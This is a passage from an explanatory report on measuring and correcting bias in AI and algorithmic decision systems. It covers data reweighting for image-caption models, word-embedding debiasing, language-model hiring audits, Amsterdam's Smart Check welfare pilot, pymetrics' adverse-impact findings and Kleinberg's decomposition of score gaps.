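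$$E[q\,(s-\pi)] = 0 \qquad E[q\,(s-\pi)\,y] = 0$$

The first condition makes the weighted share of women equal $\pi$ in the whole dataset, and the second does the same among the pairs that feature the occupation. The method extends Kamiran and Calders' idea to many overlapping groups and labels. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the weights to decide which pairs to drop, and dropping about a tenth was enough.

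Balancing the training data worked well against a general preference for one gender. A model that has to choose between the captions "man" and "woman" for ordinary photographs, most of which show neither a man nor a woman, should on average favour neither caption. Balancing reduced the preference much more than training on more data did, even when the developers used balanced data only for the last tenth of training.

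Associations between gender and occupations were harder to remove. They weakened gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. In one test, a newer kind of model was given a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had to pick the person with a particular occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap between the genders, balancing reduced the gap from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. On the first set, the share of choices that went to the favored gender fell from about 69% to 65%.

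Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect that indirect links are partly responsible. A model may associate pilots with men even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines, which appear with men elsewhere. They also tried to separate gender from such proxies, including computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference further but made the occupational associations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

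In the first experiments, balancing the data improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images to captions, because it removed many pictures of people. With better-filtered data and the newer model, balancing slightly improved both. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely a model's associations follow its training data. They used automatic methods to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women and how strongly CLIP linked the word to women. In a linear fit, the share of women in the images accounted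 for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the photographs used to test it, and for about 64% of the variation in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

This is strong evidence that the make-up of the data matters, but it doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove two thirds of the bias. The fit of a straight line measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women, and the line would still fit perfectly if a model doubled every imbalance in its data. Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on balanced data. They attribute the unexplained part to indirect links between words, the training process and amplification. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the images showed people who were not white.

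Some data corrections have closed a measured gap completely. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training examples with the gender swapped. On one of its tests, correcting only CLIP's image network this way reduced the gender gap to zero.

Careful selection of data can also matter more than the size of the model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that learn from images and captions. The hardest test used pictures of town and country cars, pasted onto matching or misleading backgrounds next to matching or misleading objects. The number of parameters barely correlated with accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. On that measure, models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, and models trained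 on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes the whole difference to filtering, although the two sets of models may also have differed in design. The test involved cars, so it is only indirect evidence about how models treat people.

### Removing a direction from word embeddings

Researchers met a similar problem in language before chatbots existed. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the difference between vectors such as "he" and "she" gives a gender direction, and that many occupations lie towards one end of it. They proposed removing this component. If $g$ is the gender direction, with length 1, and $v$ is the vector for a word that ought to be neutral, the corrected vector is

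$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

The corrected word has no component along $g$, so a test that measures bias along $g$ finds none.

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined the gender bias that remained in word vectors after correction. They took the words that had leaned most strongly towards men or women before the correction and grouped their corrected vectors into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters still largely matched the old leanings. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words that had leaned towards women, such as "receptionist".

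Suppose each word has two coordinates, the first along the gender direction, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.7), "engineer" at (−0.6, −0.8) and "mechanic" at (−0.5, −0.7). The correction sets every first coordinate to zero, but the second still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "engineer" and "mechanic". A program that uses the corrected vectors to sort job applications could still treat stereotypically female and male occupations differently. Whether it would do so depends on the task and can't be determined from the clusters.

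### How researchers test language models

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text, so researchers first need to turn its answers into a number. Three kinds of test are common.

Association tests adapt the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces when, for example, "Black" and "unpleasant" share a key. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers give them two names, such as John and Sara, and ask them to match each with words such as "professional" and "kitchen". Bai and colleagues used this method in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (PNAS, 2025). According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), they found that most current models passed explicit tests for bias but still produced racist and sexist associations.

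Researchers disagree about what such associations mean. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people have long debated what the test measures in humans, and that much simpler language models acquire similar associations from ordinary text. A model that matches Sara with "kitchen" has learned a stereotype, but it might not apply that stereotype when assessing Sara's job application.

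Researchers use question sets to test whether a model's answers reflect stereotypes. In the best known, BBQ, each question is about the people in a short scene. For example, the scene might include an older and a younger customer, and the question might be which of them struggled with a new phone. If the scene doesn't include that information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that keeps choosing the older customer shows bias.

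Tests with paired résumés come closest to a real hiring decision. As in the experiments with employers, researchers change only the name or another sign of group membership and compare the model's ratings. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method, asking, for example, how qualified the candidate is. Such tests isolate the effect of the changed detail, but different tests can find opposite biases. Knowledge at Wharton reports an audit in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites another in which models preferred résumés with white-sounding names in 85% of tests. A result for one model and task therefore does not reliably predict results for others.

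### Neutrality through incompetence

A paired test can also find no gap because the model isn't assessing the candidates. If it gives everybody 8 out of 10, including a chef who applies to be a nurse, it treats all groups equally but is useless for hiring. Webster calls this the illusion of neutrality. It is a practical example of how a classifier that does no better than chance can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds under the formulas above.

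Webster audited eight widely used AI platforms, first comparing their ratings of matched fictitious résumés, and found bias that varied with the job and with combinations of race and gender. Webster then tested whether the platforms could assess résumés competently, using some that didn't fit the job or that contained misleading keywords. Several of the platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster concludes that an audit should always test competence as well as bias.

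The same problem complicates comparisons between stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then train it further on selected examples of how it should behave, a stage called post-training or alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, using profiles that openly stated each candidate's sex, race and disability. In ten models they compared before and after post-training, post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, that of Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

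These percentages start from small numbers and imply that the advantage of women grew from about 3% to 13%, that of Black candidates from 2% to 10%, and the disability penalty from 3% to 8%. More importantly, the models barely responded to qualifications before post-training, so they appeared neutral partly because they could not judge candidates. Post-training raised the weight they gave to every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, disability therefore mattered less after post-training than before, although being female or Black mattered somewhat more.

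Wang, Shen and Thaler trace the different treatment of disability to the post-training data. In the safety examples used for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, text supporting equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar text about gender and 40% less common than text about race. This explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain the model with more text supporting equality for disabled people, so nobody yet knows whether that would correct the difference.

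### Bias without a biased record

All the corrections so far start from data that somebody can adjust. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nothing to correct. A model acts as a hiring consultant in an invented city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group, and is then told whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The model's goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. It isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

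Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in particular types of job. If $p_j$ is the share of a group's jobs that are of type $j$, the measure for that group is

$$2 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

which they average over groups and repetitions. It is 0 if a group's jobs are spread evenly and 2 if they are all of one type. Chance alone produces about 0.25, because each group gets only about ten jobs. People playing the same game averaged 0.84, and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39. A score of 1.39 is what a group would get if about 90% of its jobs were of one type and the rest were spread evenly.

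The pattern can begin with a single success. Suppose a model happens to hire a Tufa doctor, who does well. The next time it needs a doctor, hiring another Tufa looks safe, and nine times out of ten this choice succeeds too. The model never learns that a Weki would have done just as well. Each entry in its record is true and the groups supply equal numbers of applicants. The groups' positions also mostly varied from one repetition to the next, so the models had not simply learned a ranking from their training data. (Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without reasoning first, so the invented names may have influenced it.)

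Reweighting the hiring record cannot fix this, because when a model always repeats its last successful choice, the record contains no hires from the other groups to reweight.

The segregation also does not make the model worse at its assigned task, because with identical odds, every way of filling the 40 jobs leads to 36 successes on average. But a city where one group supplies nearly all the doctors and another nearly all the janitors is hardly fair.

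In a version where the groups did differ, with success rates from 75% to 90%, two models identified the best group for a type of job only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but the result is weak evidence for that explanation. Even a model that tried every group equally would hire only two or three people from each group for each type of job, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from 85%.

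Newer and larger models did better on BBQ but segregated the groups more. A question set like BBQ scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a pattern that develops over 40 decisions. Making the models' choices more random had little effect, and asking them to reason step by step usually helped only slightly. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, giving the models information about applicants' age and education helped more.

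The most effective remedy was to add diversity to the goal. Most models then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. This requires no correction to the data, but somebody has to decide that an even spread is desirable. Wu and colleagues note that enforcing diversity could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differed in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education.

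## Do corrections made in testing hold when the system is used?

Researchers tested nearly all of the corrections described so far on stored records or in simulations. In 2023, the city of Amsterdam tried one on people applying for welfare. Its model, Smart Check, picked out applications that looked worth investigating, which caseworkers had done until then. Before the trial, the city had found the model biased, reweighted the training data and confirmed that most of the targeted bias was gone.

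When the model flagged an application, one employee checked the flag, another investigated the application and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register. But investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag could still do harm.

### Which wrong flags the city counted

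The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model's code and had the city run further tests. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included assets and earlier benefits but not sex, nationality or age.

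Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

To measure bias, it chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. If $q$ is the share of the group that the model flags and $p$ is the share whose applications really are worth investigating, then

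$$\text{false positive share} = q \times (1 - \text{PPV}) = (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

The first model had the following rates:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

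The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants, so someone who looked only at flagged people would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the error rate among flagged people measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The city's measure also has a practical advantage, because staff need to investigate only the people the model flags.

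The measure is weak because it divides the number of false positives by the whole group, including people whose applications do need investigating. Going by the table, these people made up 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones.

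### A successful correction

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

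The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' method likewise gives less weight to positive cases from the group with the higher rate of positive labels, and more weight to that group's negative cases.

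The correction worked on the chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city's register entry claimed that, for almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did.

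Other gaps grew. Lighthouse Reports found that the share of flags that were wrong differed much more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. The weights in effect raise the cut-off for people whose features resemble those of non-Western applicants, so flags on those people should become more reliable and flags on others less so. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

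Unequal base rates rule out equality on every measure, but one gap can shrink without another growing, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The first model flagged 59% of the investigation-worthy cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch ones. If it had flagged 44% in both groups, and a third of its flags on non-Dutch applicants had still been wrong, the false positive shares would have been 13.3% and 13.7%, and the gap in the reliability of flags would have stayed the same.

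### The pilot of 2023

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and that its flags were hardly more reliable than the caseworkers'. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

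The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives than with the old method, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to say which account is right about performance, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

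"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the evidence for bias between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of them and 9% of the men. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.5 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Rates of 22% and 18% would give a gap of twice its standard error, which is stronger evidence but still not overwhelming.

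### What is known about the failure

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, and the training data suggest why. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications were worth investigating, and that cases of each kind otherwise looked the same in both. The odds behind every score then have to be multiplied by

$$\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.5/0.5} \approx 0.075$$

Among new applicants, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance of a real problem. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. These numbers are illustrative, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true rate. But they show how a model can rank people well and still flag far too many.

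Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but might not have made the groups equal. The gap between them could have shrunk, grown or changed direction, depending on how each group's scores are spread.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected their scores. The employees who decided which flags were wrong may have judged the groups differently, particularly because their decisions now had consequences. Some of the change may also be due to chance.

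The journalists can't distinguish between these explanations with the data they have. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only the four counts of the confusion matrix for each group. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but had to trust the city's results. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain.

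After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, the process it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city was also choosing a biased system by doing this. The objection is fair, although the pilot gave no good evidence that Smart Check would have been less biased.

### Testing every model before release

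pymetrics, an American company that screens job applicants, made a bias test part of building each model. In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published an audit of its procedure:

1. An employer has a group of its best employees in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, play twelve online games that measure traits such as attitude to risk.
2. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the way these employees play from the way a comparison group from its database plays.
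3. It runs the model on a separate test group, usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race. Each racial group makes up an equal share.
4. It compares the groups' pass rates at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the score. If they fail the four-fifths rule, pymetrics looks for a different combination of features, and it releases no model that fails.

The auditors read the code and confirmed that it carried out this test and didn't use sex or race as an input. They also tried to get a biased model through by supplying manipulated data about employees, and could not. This is good evidence that pymetrics did what it said. (pymetrics paid for the audit, before receiving the results, and four of its employees are co-authors, though the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the methods or results.)

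pymetrics said that it kept testing models on real applicants after release and replaced any model that failed, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit this stage. They also warned that the test group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job, because it contained only past players who had chosen to state their sex and race.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The study counts a position as showing adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate is less than four-fifths of the most recommended group's rate (the four-fifths rule) and the difference is statistically significant. It includes only groups with at least 30 applicants for the position.

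| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications going to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

In the pooled figures, the rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the test comfortably. But 82 of the 772 positions show adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

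Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions identified. Chance therefore can't explain most of the 82 positions they found. Without the correction, they would have counted 136.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can also hide a problem when the patterns don't cancel. In the affected positions, the models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people if they had recommended them as often as those from the most recommended group, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Spread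 over all applications from Black people, the gap is only about 7 points, too small to fail the four-fifths rule when the typical recommendation rate is near 58%.

Pooling positions can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single position. This can happen when one group applies more often for jobs that accept few people, much as wealth created the gap between conservative and liberal candidates in the earlier example. Testing each position separately avoids both mistakes, but it gives weak evidence about positions with few applicants.

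About 60% of the applicants did not state their race, and nobody knows whether they fared differently from those who did. Bommasani and colleagues also did not know how well applicants would have done the jobs or whom the employers hired. Their results therefore show that the recommendations were unequal, but not how much of the inequality reflected applicants' suitability for the work.

### Why models that passed could fail later

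The study doesn't identify why the test before release failed to prevent these gaps. A changed population is a plausible cause. If $R$ is the model's score and $t$ the cut-off, a group's pass rate is

$$q_a = P(R > t \mid A = a)$$

The model determines the score for each way of playing, but the share of each group that plays that way depends on who applies. Suppose a model recommends people who make decisions quickly, and half of each racial group in the test sample does so. The pass rates are equal. If the employer then recruits through different channels, and 60% of its white applicants but only 40% of its Black applicants decide quickly, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate falls from 1 to 0.67 without any change to the model.

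Some models may also have failed for other reasons. The auditors had checked only the standard procedure, and pymetrics could adapt it for particular clients.

Testing one model also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. For example, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been recommended for none. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent fictitious résumés to 108 large American firms, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce.

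### The vendor's answer

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver's public position appears in the yearly audits it commissions for New York City. The city's guidance seems to have auditors pool a vendor's data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which covers all models in use in 2022, found that the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 91.5% of the rate for white applicants, and it passed the company. The auditor added that the pass did not certify the system as free of bias.

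Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises the audit of 2024 data, in which Black applicants had the highest rate of any large racial group, 59.0% compared with 57.1% for white applicants. Harver concludes that its tools are "fair and unbiased". The models may well have improved, but the pooled figures can't confirm it, because those for 2018 to 2022 also passed. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

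### Equal hires, unequal shortlists

Pooling can also hide what happens between the stages of a decision. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A vacancy passes through seven stages. An employer submits it, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches the database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. Women were at a disadvantage in shortlisting, though not for every kind of job:

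| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

Women and men can be hired at the same overall rate even when their rates differ at each stage. If an analyst shortlists 90 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men, and employers then hire a third of the shortlisted women and a quarter of the shortlisted men, 30 of each get jobs. The totals also don't show which jobs people get. The agency matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those for men, and it matched women to lower salaries in 15 of 20 sectors.

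Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall selection rates would have found the system fair, which is true of hires but not of shortlists. In 2017, the overall gap in shortlisting between men and women was about 6.5 points, which an auditor could have found without grouping the vacancies by salary or hours. The equality in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends an employer a shortlist.

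By 2022, the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates had narrowed to less than 1.3 percentage points, with no documented attempt to correct it. The share of pairings that ended in shortlisting had also fallen, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. But the ratio of women's to men's rates also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9 if the two groups were of similar size. An audit in either year would therefore have been a poor guide to the size of the gap in the other year.

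The records can't show who or what caused the disparities. TalentClue's method of ranking candidates is secret, even from the agency. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The data also don't include skills or experience, so some of the gap could reflect differences in qualifications. People aged 55 and over don't appear in the records, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data.

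### Separating the causes

An auditor who finds a gap after release can test each likely cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Changed population | Run the same model, with the same cut-off, on the original test group and on the new applicants |
| Changed threshold | Apply several cut-offs to the same applicants' scores |
| Aggregation | Calculate the gap from the same decisions, first pooled and then by position or stage |
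| Human decisions | Have staff judge a random sample of applications without seeing the model's output |

Comparing pooled results with results by position is the easiest of these checks because it needs no new data, and it gave a clear result for pymetrics. The effect of changing the threshold is also easy to check if the organisation has kept everyone's scores. The journalists in the Amsterdam case couldn't check this because they had only the counts at one threshold.

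Testing for a changed population requires access to the model. This is feasible, as pymetrics showed when, at the researchers' request, it ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 of the applicants. It could do the same with the original test group and the real applicants for each of the 82 positions. If a model passed on the test group but failed on the applicants at the same cut-off, the likely explanation would be the difference between the two groups.

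Human decisions are the hardest to isolate because they also determine the data. In Amsterdam, employees decided which flags counted as wrong, and in Barcelona, analysts chose the search terms. A system that screens people out leaves no record of how they would have performed. Bana therefore recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, see how they fare, and repeat this regularly, because the work may change while the algorithm stays the same.

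## What gap between groups remains when every statistical bias is gone?

Even a system with a perfect label, complete inputs and flawless training may give two groups different average scores, because the groups really differ in the outcome it predicts. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) call this remaining difference structural disadvantage and give an equation that separates it from the gaps that a system's designers add.

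### Four parts of a gap

Suppose an employer scores job applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Let $x$ be a complete description of an applicant. The equation uses five functions:

- $f(x)$ is the applicant's true productivity.
- $g(x)$ is the measure of performance that the employer chooses to predict, such as a manager's rating.
- $r(x)$ is the part of the description that the model receives, such as an application form.
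- $h(r(x))$ is the ideal prediction of $g(x)$ from that form.
- $t(r(x))$ is the score from the model that the employer actually trains.

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ now stand for the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups that fit description $x$. For any function $v$, the difference between the two groups' averages is

$$D(v) = \sum_x [p(x) - q(x)]\,v(x)$$

The gap in scores is $D(t \circ r)$, where $t \circ r$ means applying $r$ first and then $t$. Write $G_t$ for this gap, and $G_f$, $G_g$ and $G_h$ for the gaps in $f$, $g$ and $h \circ r$. Adding and subtracting the other three gaps doesn't change the value of $G_t$, so

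$$G_t = G_f + (G_g - G_f) + (G_h - G_g) + (G_t - G_h)$$

The first term is structural disadvantage. The other three are the gaps added by the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. In an invented example, the averages are:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, $f$ | 70 | 64 | 6 | |
| Managers' ratings, $g$ | 71.5 | 62.5 | 9 | +3 |
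| Ideal prediction from the form, $h \circ r$ | 72 | 62 | 10 | +1 |
| Trained model's score, $t \circ r$ | 71 | 63 | 8 | −2 |

Managers underrate the disadvantaged group, which adds 3 points to the gap. The application form records which school applicants attended but not their grades, so the model can't identify people who did well at a poor school, and this adds 1 point. The training procedure pulls every score a fifth of the way towards the overall average of 67, which removes 2 points. Together with the 6-point gap in true productivity, these make a total gap of 6 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 8 points. If the employer measured true productivity, collected every relevant input and trained the model perfectly, the last three terms would be zero and the 6-point gap would remain.

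A 6-point gap in scores doesn't prove that every bias is gone. If training removed 4 points instead of 2, the gap would also be 6, but only because three distortions cancelled out. If the employer adjusted the data until the groups had equal average scores, the last three terms would have to add up to −6, which by this accounting is a bias in favour of the disadvantaged group.

### What the equation assumes

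The algebra works for any function $f$, so it can't show that an employer has chosen the right one. Kleinberg and colleagues mention police officers, some of whom are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents. Suppose a police department's model scores the advantaged group 8 points higher. If good policing means making arrests, and the advantaged group is 6 points better at that, the design added 2 points to the gap. If it means building rapport, and the disadvantaged group is 2 points better at that, the design added 10 points, even though the scores are the same.

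The equation also treats productivity as a fact about the applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm where women produce less because the workplace is hostile to them. If $f$ is productivity at that firm, the resulting gap counts as structural disadvantage, although the employer causes it and could end it. A model trained on the firm's records can predict how productive women will be there, but not how productive they would be if the hostility ended.

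In practice the employer rarely observes $f$, so it usually can't compute the 6 points or the 3. The split also depends on the order of the steps. An analyst who first asked how well the form predicts true productivity, and then switched to managers' ratings, could assign different amounts to inputs and outcome.

Real differences between groups are still plausible. Kleinberg and colleagues cite figures showing that Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to be poor, and that the average Black household has about a seventh of the wealth of the average white one. They think it would be remarkable if these economic differences had no effect on children's later results.

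### Accuracy about an unjust situation

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that an accurate system can perpetuate injustice. His example is a tool for deciding whom to jail before trial that makes no mistakes, and so satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. Some legal scholars call criteria that a perfect classifier always meets "bias preserving". Green argues that past and present discrimination has created conditions in which Black Americans are more likely to commit crimes, and that unequal policing doesn't explain the whole difference. Courts using the tool would therefore jail a larger share of Black defendants, in effect punishing them for conditions that others had imposed on their communities.

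*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) shows formally that predictive parity holds if an employer can predict perfectly who will be profitable and hires exactly those people. Everyone it hires is then profitable, whatever their group, no matter how few people it hires from one group or why.

They also used the COMPAS data to estimate how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores. The first lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The second keeps the actual scores. The third gives a 10 to everyone who later reoffended and a 1 to everyone else.

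| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants scoring above 4 | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants scoring above 4 | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Reoffending rate above 4, Black | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffending rate above 4, white | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Average jail time, white | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
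| Gap in jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |

Perfect prediction removes the gap in reoffending rates among high scorers but leaves the gap in jail time almost unchanged. The estimates of jail time are uncertain because they assume that scores were as good as random among people with the same recorded features, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Black defendants spend longer in jail under perfect prediction although fewer of them score above 4, possibly because every future reoffender gets the top score of 10. The adjustment by race halves the gap in jail time, but about two thirds of the reduction comes from jailing white defendants for longer.

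Kleinberg and colleagues have a strong reply for cases where better prediction means fewer people in jail. Using five years of New York City cases, they compared judges' decisions with a model that predicted who would fail to appear in court. The judges had jailed many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones. By following the model, the city could in principle have cut its jail population by 42% with no more missed court dates. Of the roughly 50,000 people jailed each year, nearly 90% of them Black or Hispanic, about 20,000 would have stayed out of jail. So a more accurate tool can greatly help a disadvantaged group without reducing its share of the jail population. Green accepts that accurate scores may help Black defendants whom judges would wrongly consider dangerous, but his objection concerns those who really are high-risk.

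### Can an analyst subtract the effect of sex?

Some methods, such as counterfactual fairness, go beyond comparing averages and try to isolate the effect of a protected attribute. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that trying to isolate the effect of sex is a conceptual mistake.

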